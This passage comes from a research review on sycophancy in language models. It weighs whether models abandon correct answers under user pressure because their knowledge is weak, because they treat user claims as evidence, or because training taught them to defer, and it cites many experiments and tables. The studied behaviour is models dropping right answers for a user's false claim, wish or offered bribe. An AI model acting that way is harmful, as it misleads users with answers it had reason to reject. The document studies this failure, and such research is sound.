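But the comparison leaves out the puzzles that a model solved between 20 and 80% of the time. The paper's totals imply that these puzzles account for 184 of the 309 concessions on deep puzzles, and that the models gave way in about 45% of conversations about them. This is higher than the rate on puzzles they could hardly ever solve, perhaps because the models that yield most also have the most puzzles in the middle range. The paper doesn't report how many of the 184 began with a correct answer. The models' knowledge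 was shaky in these cases, but a model may sometimes have worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. Whether that is a knowledge gap depends on how reliably a model must solve a problem to count as knowing the answer.

The team also tested what happens when a model becomes able to solve the puzzles, by rerunning Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with extended reasoning at its maximum. Luna's success rate on deep puzzles rose from 24% to 98% and Sonnet's from 70% to 100%, and neither model adopted the user's answer in any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations. Some of Sonnet's replies on the hardest problems exceeded the length limit and so don't count, but its rate of adopting the user's answer also fell by about 8 percentage points in the conversations that had countable replies under both settings.

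Sonnet's improvement on the puzzles with reasoning is what we would expect if weak knowledge caused the concessions. However, some of that improvement could come from a greater willingness to disagree. Reasoning also cut Sonnet's endorsement of users' personal choices from 44% to 25%, even though there was no problem to solve. Luna's endorsement rate barely changed, at about 90%.

### Yielding on answers that look secure

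Other studies find the same broad pattern, with larger exceptions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports less sycophancy on easier questions. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered theorems from recent mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false version for 47.7% of the problems whose original version it couldn't prove, and for 21.5% of those it could. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were almost equal, at 43.2% and 42.4%. A model that can prove a true theorem may still miss a subtle error in a false one, so its knowledge may be weak even on some problems whose original version it could prove.

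Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty by asking seven models the same medical, economics and business questions 50 or 100 times and recording how much the answers varied. They then suggested a new, incorrect option and asked the model to choose between it and its first answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way, and on 77% of those where its answers had varied. GPT-5.4's rates on medical diagnosis were nearly equal, at 17% and 18%. Across the seven models, the average switching rate on consistently answered questions ranged from 10% in economics to 29% in diagnosis.

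Guo's team calls this yielding under certainty "pure sycophancy" and attributes it to training. Someone who favours the weak-knowledge view could reply that consistency isn't the same as knowledge. A model may give the same answer a hundred times because of a misconception, and the researchers didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It may also have no way to verify an answer it always gives. This is a fair point about difficult medical questions, but if every abandoned answer counts as weak simply because the model abandoned it, no experiment could provide evidence against the view. Yang's puzzles avoid this problem because the solver fixed the number of clues before any model attempted the puzzles.

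*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives a clearer case of models giving way on problems they had solved. It tests models as tutors in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. A student presents correct work but insists that it is wrong. Commercial models rejected the work on 12.4% of the problems they had solved, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark also supports the distinction between solving and checking, since five models confirmed correct work more often than they solved the problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, solved 64.5% of the problems and confirmed correct work on 76%.

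Greater ability doesn't always bring greater resistance. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved 76 of 100 hard arithmetic problems that came with wrong hints but followed the hint on 8. The much older GPT-3.5 solved only 43 and never followed the hint, although it followed hints on 24 to 32% of an easier set. The paper suggests that a model needs some skill to construct a plausible route to a wrong result. This exception rests on only 100 problems and two models, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if models deferred where their knowledge was weak.

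Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models on moral dilemmas and found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on dilemmas where a model's own answers had varied than on those where they had all agreed. But dilemmas with consistent answers were much more common, and for the three models that the opinion moved most, those dilemmas accounted for about half of the total effect.

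In an arithmetic test by the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical working in 15% of its replies when the user did not object, and in 70 to 91% under most of the polite objections. When it showed its working, it usually reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, seldom benefited from the chance to check. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and Haiku replied without showing working, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

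## The case that models weigh the user's claim as evidence

Shapira and colleagues think that most accounts of factual sycophancy overemphasize the user's role. Models revise their answers in response to many kinds of text in the prompt, which the team calls in-context updating, and they would be of little use if they didn't. The shop's assistant has to drop its guess about the returns period when it reads the policy page. On this view, the assistant uses the same process to respond to a customer's "I'm sure it's 60", but gives the claim more weight than it deserves.

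This explanation is compatible with the claim that raters reward agreement. Preference training could be one reason why models give the user's claim too much weight. The disagreement is about whether a model that gives way is accommodating the user or revising its answer too readily because it treats the user's claim as evidence.

### Judging an update by what the model could see

Saying that a model gives a user's claim too much weight requires a standard for how much weight is right. Shapira's team judges an update ex ante, by the support available when the model answers rather than by whether the answer is correct, and the term "warranted update" is based on this standard. A model that accepts a misprint in a standard textbook has therefore updated well, but a model that accepts a user's lucky guess has not.

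By this standard, some of the changes from wrong to right answers that Fanous and colleagues counted may have been unwarranted even though they helped. Their strongest objections included fabricated citations, and a model that can't check a citation isn't clearly at fault for taking it seriously. The same applies to many of Shapira's own experiments, in which a textbook or an expert endorses a wrong answer. A model that follows the textbook gets the question wrong, but it clearly gives a claim too much weight only when it defers to a user who says just "I believe the answer is C."

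How much weight an in-between claim deserves is a question the team leaves open. *BASIL* offers one way to approach it without an answer key. The researchers ask a model how probable an outcome X is, and how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the model should state after seeing the evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

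Suppose a model gives outcome X a probability of 0.30, and evidence E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. After seeing E, the model should give X a probability of 0.46. *BASIL* also measures the final probability in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party predicting X, and with the user predicting X. If the model in this example gives 0.46, 0.50 and 0.60, the last increase of 0.10 is due to the prediction coming from the user. *BASIL* reports sycophantic shifts in belief across forecasts of how conversations end, moral judgements and judgements of what a culture finds acceptable. The shifts mostly added error in models that already updated too much. In a model that updates too little, a user's opinion could accidentally move the answer closer to the correct probability.

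### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira's team tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. For the main experiments they kept only questions that a model first answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, had picked as the most plausible. In one version the sentence came with the question, and in another it came afterwards, as a challenge beginning "Are you sure?" The models could reply only with the letter of an option.

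The first experiment varied who made the claim. In some versions, the user said "I believe the answer is C" or reported that a friend had picked C. In others, a professor, a fact-checked encyclopedia or two independent experts gave C as the answer. All of these sources led models to abandon correct answers, and the credible ones did so far more often than the user. If models gave way only to win the user's approval, an encyclopedia entry should have had much less effect. But the evidence view does not easily explain why the friend had less influence than the user, since neither offered any support for the claim.

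Most of these claims still reach the model through the user, who might be quoting the encyclopedia because they agree with it. *BASIL* predicts some sycophancy in its third-party condition because a prompt that mentions only one outside opinion may hint at the user's own. So the experiment shows that the effect doesn't require the words "I believe", but it doesn't rule out the user's influence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with real evidence. They gave four open models notes supporting the right answers to questions the models had got wrong, presented either as reference notes or as the user's own claims. The table shows how often the models then corrected themselves, averaged over four sets of questions.

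| Model | Reference note | Same content as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 40.0% |

If the models changed their answers mainly to please users, they should have accepted corrections from a user at least as readily as corrections from a reference. All four accepted the user's corrections less readily, as we would expect if they gave more weight to a reference than to a person in a chat.

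### Stated accuracy and lookup tools

In the next experiment, Shapira's team varied only the source's track record, describing it as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

Bayes's rule gives an idea of how large the differences should be. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a source is right with probability p and its mistakes fall evenly on the other nine options, its endorsement should multiply the odds of the endorsed option, relative to the model's own answer, by:

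9p / (1 − p)

This comes to 2.25 for the 20% source, 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. Even the 20% source carries a little information, because blind guessing would be right only 10% of the time. A model that starts at 18 to 1 in favour of its own answer should move to 8 to 1 for the 20% source, 2 to 1 for the 50% source and 1 to 4.5 for the 90% source, so it should switch only for the 90% source. In practice the right shift would be smaller, because the endorsed option was tempting, so an unreliable source would probably choose it more often than the others.

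The experiment therefore shows that models respond in the right direction, but it doesn't show that they respond by the right amount. In the city experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, Gemma responded in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

The team also tested whether it mattered how the information arrived. In one condition, the model had to call a tool named "lookup_answer", which returned the wrong option. In another, the user only said that the tool had returned that option. The real tool result was among the most influential sources in the study, but for most models the user's report had nearly as much influence. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the apparent weight of a lookup result matters more than whether it comes from the tool or the user.

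This is also a good example of careless weighing. A result the model fetched itself is better evidence than a user's account of one, since the user may have misread it or made it up. In the shop, a customer who writes "your own system says 60 days" would be giving the assistant little more than a bare assertion, but these results suggest that the assistant might treat the claim almost like an entry in the system.

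### A user and a professor who disagree

To test whether models give the user priority over other sources, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user and another source each backed a different wrong answer. In one version, a university professor says one option is correct and the user believes it is another. The researchers then swapped the two answers, so that the user and the source each backed both options once, and varied which statement came first.

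Varying the order was necessary because a preference for the last text in the prompt could otherwise have looked like a preference for professors or for users. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) reports that all the models it tested favoured whichever answer came last, and that they agreed with the user more when the user's opinion came last.

When models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This is difficult to explain if the user's approval is the main influence on them. But the result covers only cases in which a model gave up a correct answer for one of two wrong ones. It doesn't show whether a model would keep relying on a correct document when a user disputes it, which is the situation in Olson's argument and in the shop.

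### An answer the user will never see

A user can influence a model both by making a claim and by being the person who will read the reply. People who flatter tend to do it when the other person is listening. The researchers therefore told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness.

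The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and whether approval affected the score. They also added a choice between RELAY and SAFE to the prompt containing the factual question. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The best move was RELAY when the user could see the reply and SAFE when only the grader could. In other versions, SAFE was better either way, to detect models that simply chose RELAY whenever the user could see the reply. The researchers report that the models understood the instructions and used them when they affected the best choice.

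These checks show that the models could use the information, but not that they believed it in whatever sense matters for sycophancy. A model could work out the best move from the stated rules and still answer the factual question as it would in any other chat.

Even if the models took the instructions at face value, the test is better at ruling out calculated flattery than a trained habit. If training has taught a model to go along with statements such as "I believe the answer is C", it may do so wherever they appear, without estimating who will read the reply. The result is therefore compatible with the habit view, as long as that view doesn't claim that models seek approval in the moment.

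### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the price of resistance

If sycophancy is part of a general readiness to update, the models that best resist users may also resist good evidence. The team tested this on a different mix of questions. In half, the model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other half, the model had answered wrongly and the user suggested the right one.

| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
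|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were right, so the first row doesn't show how often each model abandoned correct answers, but the totals do set limits on that rate. To reach 78% overall, Sonnet must have given up at least 56% of its correct answers to the user, while Opus gave up at most 42%. Opus's firmness also led it to reject valid corrections. By similar arithmetic, it accepted at most 54% of those that came from a trustworthy source. Sonnet accepted at least 96% of them, but it also adopted at least 96% of the wrong answers that trustworthy sources suggested.

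A model that weighed evidence well would have a low figure in the first row and a high one in the second. Sonnet's rate rose by 20 percentage points when the source was better and Opus's by only 6, so Opus looks less sycophantic mainly because it changes its answers less often.

Sonnet's figures are also surprising because Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the same model almost never adopted a user's answer on plain facts. But MMLU-Pro questions are harder, and the researchers who used them picked the most tempting wrong option each time. The models also had to answer with a single letter. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test suggests that this restriction could make a large difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reached the right answer in that test when it wrote out its working.

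Across models, the rates of adopting the user's and the source's suggestions could rise and fall together simply because some models hold their first answers more strongly than others. To rule this out, the team tested the same model with added system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and didn't mention other sources. These prompts reduced adoption of the source's suggestions as well as the user's, and the sizes of the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). The open models showed the same pattern with prompts and with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers.

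### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without having a common cause inside the model. Shapira and colleagues looked for one by removing weights from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set the weight to zero:

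predicted rise in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The loss is the negative log probability of the reply, so it rises as the reply becomes less likely. If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is −5, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. The team also used ordinary factual answers and general instructions to estimate how much each weight mattered for behaviour they wanted to keep. They protected the weights that mattered most for that behaviour, then set to zero the 1,000 others that seemed to contribute most to giving way. These were about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

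The estimates treat each weight separately and can miss weights that matter only in combination, so the real test was how the models behaved after the selected weights were removed. When the user stated a false belief or doubted a correct answer in the style of the original examples, Llama's flip rate on new questions fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. When the user pushed back after Llama had already answered, its flip rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Scores on general tests changed little, although Qwen lost a few points on some tests of knowledge and programming. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost all ability to use context.

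They had become less responsive to good sources, even though the examples used to choose the weights contained no such sources. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
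| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of a user's false claim fell by 35% and that of a reliable correction by 53%, so the model lost more of the useful behaviour than of the harmful one. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where the influence of a false claim fell by 42% and that of a reliable correction by 25%.

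The "before" columns also give some idea of how excessive the original weight was. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270. To justify that on a four-option question, a speaker would have to be right about 99% of the time, assuming their mistakes were spread evenly across the other options. Probabilities read off single letters can be far too extreme, as Qwen's very large shifts suggest, so it is safer to compare effects within each model. A user's bare claim had 86% of the effect of a reliable source making the same false claim in Llama, and 66% in Qwen.

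The team then selected weights again, using only examples in which a reliable source had changed the model's answer. In Llama, 39% of these weights were also in the original set, and in Qwen 30%. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts overlapped by about 1%. By this measure, deferring to users and updating on sources share some weights, but well under half of those selected, so part of the deference may be specific to users.

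Ma and colleagues also found an overlap, using a different method. They estimated which internal components contributed most when each of their four models gave way to pressure, and which contributed most when it accepted evidence. On one set of questions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same. Training the models to resist pressure also often made them worse at accepting evidence. Some of the overlap in components may exist only because the researchers compared both situations with a conversation that had no second message, so components that respond to any follow-up would appear on both lists. Shapira's examples included claims that came with the question, so this explanation doesn't account for that result.

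The shared machinery doesn't seem to extend to other forms of sycophancy, so the evidence view, if right, may apply only to factual claims. Removing the weights did not consistently change how generously the models praised a user's poems or arguments, or how readily they validated a user's view of a personal conflict.

### Effects that evidence does not explain

Models agree more with a claim when it comes from the user than when it comes from a friend or other neutral third party, which is the most direct sign that evidence isn't the whole explanation. The same gap appears in older and smaller models even when no friend passes the opinion on. This makes it harder to explain the gap by arguing that second-hand opinions deserve less weight than first-hand ones. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models of similar size and found that "I believe" led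 to more agreement with wrong answers than "They believe", though neither phrase gives a reason to trust the speaker.

The same study varied the user's stated expertise from beginner to advanced, with some advanced users claiming to be professors. The rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Someone weighing evidence should care whether a claim about computer science comes from a beginner or a professor in the field.

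*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* reports a more complicated pattern in 14 open models, which answered about 42,000 factual questions. Whether users called themselves experts or said they had no expertise changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Yet "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 points when X was wrong, and users who said they were very sure influenced the models more than users who said they weren't. If a user's claim to be an expert deserves little weight because anyone can type it, so do a quote from an unnamed expert and a user's statement that they are very sure. The models seem to respond to some of the usual signs of good evidence without checking whether the evidence is there.

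Asking "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect in that study, cutting accuracy from about 57% to 28% when X was wrong. This drop is probably weaker evidence than it seems, since X is a reasonable answer to a question about what "we" think. The paper acknowledges that the wording may have changed the task.

Task requests raise a similar difficulty. *Pander Score* measures how far the belief a model expresses moves with the user's apparent belief, after removing prompts that contain new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log odds. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from roughly 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users gave the models a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. These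 scores cover only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. Putting a claim inside a task doesn't make it better supported, so the increase probably comes more from training to carry out instructions than from weighing evidence.

The result that is hardest for Shapira and colleagues to explain comes from their own pruning experiment. Some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I really want the answer to be B" or "I'd be pleased if you said B". A wish is not evidence about which answer is right, so a model that was only overestimating the user's reliability would have no reason to change its answer. Yet before pruning, wishes changed Llama's answer on 57.7% of questions, almost exactly the rate for the original prompts about beliefs and doubts. They changed Qwen's on 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for the original prompts. Some of the wishes are close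 to instructions, and these are small models, so frontier models might behave differently.

The same models did treat wishes differently from claimed reasons when a system prompt asked them to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing. With that prompt, Llama gave way to wishes on only 4.3% of questions, but it still gave way on 79.2% when users claimed to have a reason for their answer, down from 89.7% without the prompt. Qwen's rate for wishes fell to 41.8%, while its rate for claimed reasons hardly changed. Both models could therefore distinguish what a user wanted from what a user argued, at least to some extent, but without the prompt Qwen gave way to wishes about as often as to arguments.

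## Testing whether the model knew the answer before the pressure

Giving way to a user is a behaviour gap only if the model had the right answer to begin with. Pokharel and Agrawal check whether the model's first answer was correct. De Marez and colleagues measure how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a particular wrong one.

### The same objection to right and wrong answers

Pokharel and Agrawal call their four cells (right or wrong, kept or changed) the SC-matrix, where SC stands for sycophancy and competence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite popular misconceptions, and 100 exam-style questions from GlobalMMLU, in fields such as medicine and business. The models answered the same questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

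Each model first answered a multiple-choice question without pressure. The user then objected in one of four ways: saying "That is incorrect", claiming that most people disagree, asking "Are you sure?", or making an appeal that ended "It means a lot to me that you reconsider." Each model went through 2,400 trials on each dataset. The cell shares below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them. For Llama on TruthfulQA, for example, 23.4 / (23.4 + 24.5) gives 49%.

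| Model and dataset | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed | Flips from right answers | Flips from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 24.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% | 41.2% | 49% | 79% |
| Llama, GlobalMMLU | 18.0% | 32.1% | 7.5% | 42.3% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 40.8% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen, GlobalMMLU | 36.6% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 44% | 68% |
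| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 60.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 14.7% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, GlobalMMLU | 60.9% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 23% | 69% |

All three models dropped wrong answers much more often than right ones, as the weak-knowledge view predicts. But when an objection included no reason, GPT-5.4 mini gave up more than a fifth of its right answers, and Llama gave up about half or more.

How often a model changes its answer under pressure is a poor measure of how much accuracy it loses. On TruthfulQA, Llama changed its answer in 65% of trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 31%, yet GPT-5.4 mini seems to have lost more accuracy, about 10 percentage points compared with Llama's 6. Changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy, and about 40 to 45% of the changes from wrong answers were to the right one. The estimates of lost accuracy are rough because they rely on that 40 to 45% figure,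 which is an average over both datasets.

The most effective objection also differed by model. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% of its right TruthfulQA answers and 48% of its right GlobalMMLU answers after "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer", but only 13 to 18% after any other objection. It may have treated the flat denial as stronger evidence, or the request to reconsider as an instruction to answer differently. Llama gave up the most right answers after the emotional appeal, 60% and 76% on the two benchmarks. That fits the trained-behaviour view better, since the user's feelings have no bearing on the answer. However, the appeal also included a firmer denial ("I really don't think that's the right answer") than the plain "Are you sure?".

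### Most deferential in its best language

Comparing languages gives a different result from comparing questions. Qwen was most accurate in English, answering 70% of TruthfulQA and 73% of GlobalMMLU correctly, but it gave up 64% and 63% of those right answers. In Japanese it answered only 60% and 52% correctly, but gave up just 10% and 25% of its right answers. If Qwen yielded mainly where its knowledge was weak, it should have given up a larger share of its right answers in Japanese than in English.

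Across the six languages, all three models tended to flip from right answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because each correlation rests on six points. A mixed-effects regression, which allows for grouped data, showed a clear link in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset. But Qwen's difference between English and Japanese is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

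Pokharel and Agrawal don't establish what causes the difference between languages. Examples of an assistant conceding to a user may be more common in English training data, which would fit the trained-behaviour view. But Qwen also gave up fairly few of its right answers in Chinese (22% and 32%), and its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, presumably trained it on many Chinese conversations.

### When an unexplained objection justifies a change

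None of the four objections includes a wrong answer. When a model drops a wrong answer after being told "That is incorrect", the objection is true and the change may be justified. The paper's label for this cell, "uninformed deference", is therefore too harsh for some of the trials in it.

The same problem affects the cell the paper calls "true sycophancy". Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 40% and option C 35%, with the other two options sharing the rest. It answers B, which happens to be right, and the user objects. If users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones, the objection should double the weight of every option except B. B then falls to 25% and C rises to 44%, so the model should switch, even though C is wrong. In the experiment the user objected every time, so the objection carried no information, but the models had no way to detect that.

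Knowing which answers the models switched to doesn't show whether they usefully reconsidered. On a question with four options, a random move away from a wrong answer reaches the right one a third of the time, and with three options, half the time. A success rate of 40 to 45% could therefore reflect some useful reconsideration or almost none. Having the user name a wrong answer would remove much of this ambiguity, because a model that switched to it would be following the user rather than just choosing again. But Gupta and colleagues found that adding a named answer to scripted objections can also greatly increase how often models follow the user, so Pokharel and Agrawal's rates may not apply to users who insist on a particular answer.

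### How much pressure an answer can take

A model that answers correctly at first may be nearly certain or may only slightly prefer that answer. De Marez and colleagues use the truth margin to distinguish these cases. At a margin of 2, the true answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the false one, or 88% against 12%. Pressure that lowers the margin by 1.5 leaves it at 0.5, so the true answer still leads with 62%. Pressure that lowers it by 2.5 leaves it at −0.5, and the true answer falls to 38%. If only the answers were recorded, the weaker pressure would appear to have had no effect and the stronger to have reversed the model's answer completely, although their effects on the margin differ by only 1.

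The researchers applied this measure to 56 open models from six families, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and one plausible false one, and they averaged the results over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second. They put the pressure in the same prompt as the question, so the models had no earlier answer to keep or change.

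Two filters removed questions that a model couldn't answer. The model had to prefer the true answer in the neutral two-option prompt and give the correct answer in its own words at least once in 20 attempts. The models could reliably answer most of the questions that passed, even though the second filter required only one correct attempt. The median was 19 correct attempts out of 20, and just 6.6% of the questions passed with only one.

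| Text added to the question | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 0.55 |
| The user is very sure of the false answer | 0.47 |
| A random person endorses the false answer | 0.46 |
| The user offers money for the false answer | 0.33 |
| Most people endorse the false answer | 0.21 |
| The user believes the false answer but is very unsure | 0.17 |
| Five controls that endorse no answer | below 0.01 |

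Weak knowledge can't account for all of this. For about 26% of the retained items, the model answered correctly in fewer than half of its attempts. Even if the expert's claim flipped all of these, it must also have flipped roughly two fifths of the better-known items to reach 0.55. This rough estimate weights all items equally.

The ranking of sources only partly supports the evidence view. Experts sway models more than strangers do, and users who sound sure sway them more than users who don't. But a single stranger had more than twice the effect of a majority, and an offer of money had twice the effect of a hesitant opinion, although a bribe is no evidence of which answer is true. Status and rewards had almost no effect unless the prompt also pointed to a false answer. The controls showed this by having the user claim to be a child or a professor, for instance, or promise a reward, without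 naming an answer. Pokharel and Agrawal's objections named no answer either, yet they often changed models' answers, probably because they disputed an answer that the model had already given.

### What size and instruction tuning change

When two models face the same question and the same pressure, the difference between their final margins has two parts:

difference in final margin = difference in truth margin − difference in push

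Suppose a small model favours the correct answer by a margin of 2 and pressure lowers it by 2.5, while a large model starts with a margin of 5 and the same pressure lowers it by 4. The large model ends at 1 and keeps the correct answer, while the small one ends at −0.5 and gives it up. The large model finishes 1.5 points higher because it started 3 points higher and lost 1.5 points more.

Instruction tuning had much the same effect as the extra size in this example. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, it raised the median truth margin by 10.75 and worsened the push term by only 2.67. On the same items, the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Instruction-tuned models generally give more extreme probabilities, so De Marez and colleagues also divided each model's figures by the spread of its margins. After that adjustment, the tuned models still favoured the truth by a much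 larger margin, but the difference in how far pressure pushed them was no longer distinguishable from zero.

From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the margin grew by 2.88 in base models and 7.68 in instruction-tuned ones. Pressure had slightly more effect on the larger base models but less effect on the larger tuned ones. This helps explain why tuning sometimes hurt small models. Tuning reduced the worst-case flip rate in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

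A larger typical margin doesn't guarantee fewer flips, because only answers near the threshold can flip. Under bribery, tuning prevented flips on 327 items but caused new ones on 301 others, so the flip rate barely changed.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned models gave up even their most certain answers. But those models mostly did so after an objection to an answer they had already given, a situation De Marez's team didn't test. The comparison of base and tuned models also uses only 87 distinct questions, and the average benefit of tuning is not statistically secure if one treats the 23 pairs as a sample of all possible models.

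### Allowing a model to start out unsure

A forced choice makes an unsure model seem to have an answer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let models answer yes, no or uncertain. They asked Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 factual questions from real Chinese search queries, with extended reasoning on and off. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?", or the same with "No".

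In another version, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts supported it. It also defined when to reply yes, no or uncertain. The table gives the percentages of correct, incorrect and uncertain replies, in that order, for four of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| Model | Plain question | User states the wrong answer | Same, with the instruction |
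|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 61.3 / 29.3 / 9.5 | 56.1 / 41.4 / 2.5 | 63.3 / 33.5 / 3.2 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning off | 51.5 / 21.0 / 27.5 | 47.4 / 22.1 / 30.5 | 47.3 / 15.8 / 36.9 |
| Doubao, reasoning off | 44.3 / 12.5 / 43.2 | 42.1 / 21.6 / 36.3 | 37.8 / 12.3 / 50.0 |
| Doubao, reasoning on | 62.8 / 21.1 / 16.1 | 63.0 / 31.1 / 5.9 | 58.5 / 31.5 / 10.0 |

Accuracy alone can hide the effect of user pressure. When the user was wrong, the share of correct answers from Doubao with reasoning hardly changed, but its share of incorrect answers rose by 10 points as uncertain replies became false ones. With reasoning on, 39.8% of Doubao's uncertain replies and 56.1% of Qwen's changed to the user's wrong answer. These models had said they didn't know, so the failures look more like knowledge gaps than behaviour gaps. They are still failures, because the models could have kept answering "uncertain",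 which was the better reply.

It is harder to classify cases where the model changes from a correct answer to "uncertain". Without reasoning, DeepSeek switched to the user's wrong answer on 12.1% of the questions it had answered correctly, and changed to "uncertain" on another 18.4%. A test that offered only yes and no would have had to count each change to "uncertain" as either keeping the correct answer or switching to the wrong one.

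The instruction mostly made the models more cautious, except for Qwen, which became more accurate. For Doubao without reasoning, it cut incorrect answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, but correct answers fell too and half of all replies became "uncertain". When the user's belief was right, the same instruction reduced Doubao's accuracy from 52.7% to 42.5%. The added definitions may have caused part of this shift towards "uncertain", since they required the model to give that reply whenever it lacked confidence. Testing a version with only the warning against accommodating the user would help separate the warning's effect from that of the definitions.

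### Answers, confidence and belief

*PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, tracks models' confidence as well as their answers. The researchers gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert, such as a physician, confidently endorsing a wrong option. They sorted the results into eight categories by whether the first answer was right, whether it changed, and whether the final answer matched the expert's.

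The categories matter because the paper's main measure, the follow rate, counts every final answer that matches the false claim. For GPT-5 that was 47 answers, or 3.6%. In 35 of those cases, GPT-5 had already given the same wrong answer without the expert. Chance alone would produce about 34 such matches, because GPT-5 got 101 questions wrong and a randomly chosen wrong option should match its own mistake about a third of the time. Only 7 of its 1,201 correct answers changed to the expert's wrong answer. Even if users had no effect on a model's answers, its follow rate would still be about a third of its error rate, so the follow rate exaggerates deference most in subjects where the model makes the most errors.

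GPT-4, a much older model, did defer to the expert. It adopted the expert's answer on 698 of the 939 questions it had answered correctly (74%), and on 93% of the questions where it had made a different mistake. It was again less likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones, but it still gave up most of them.

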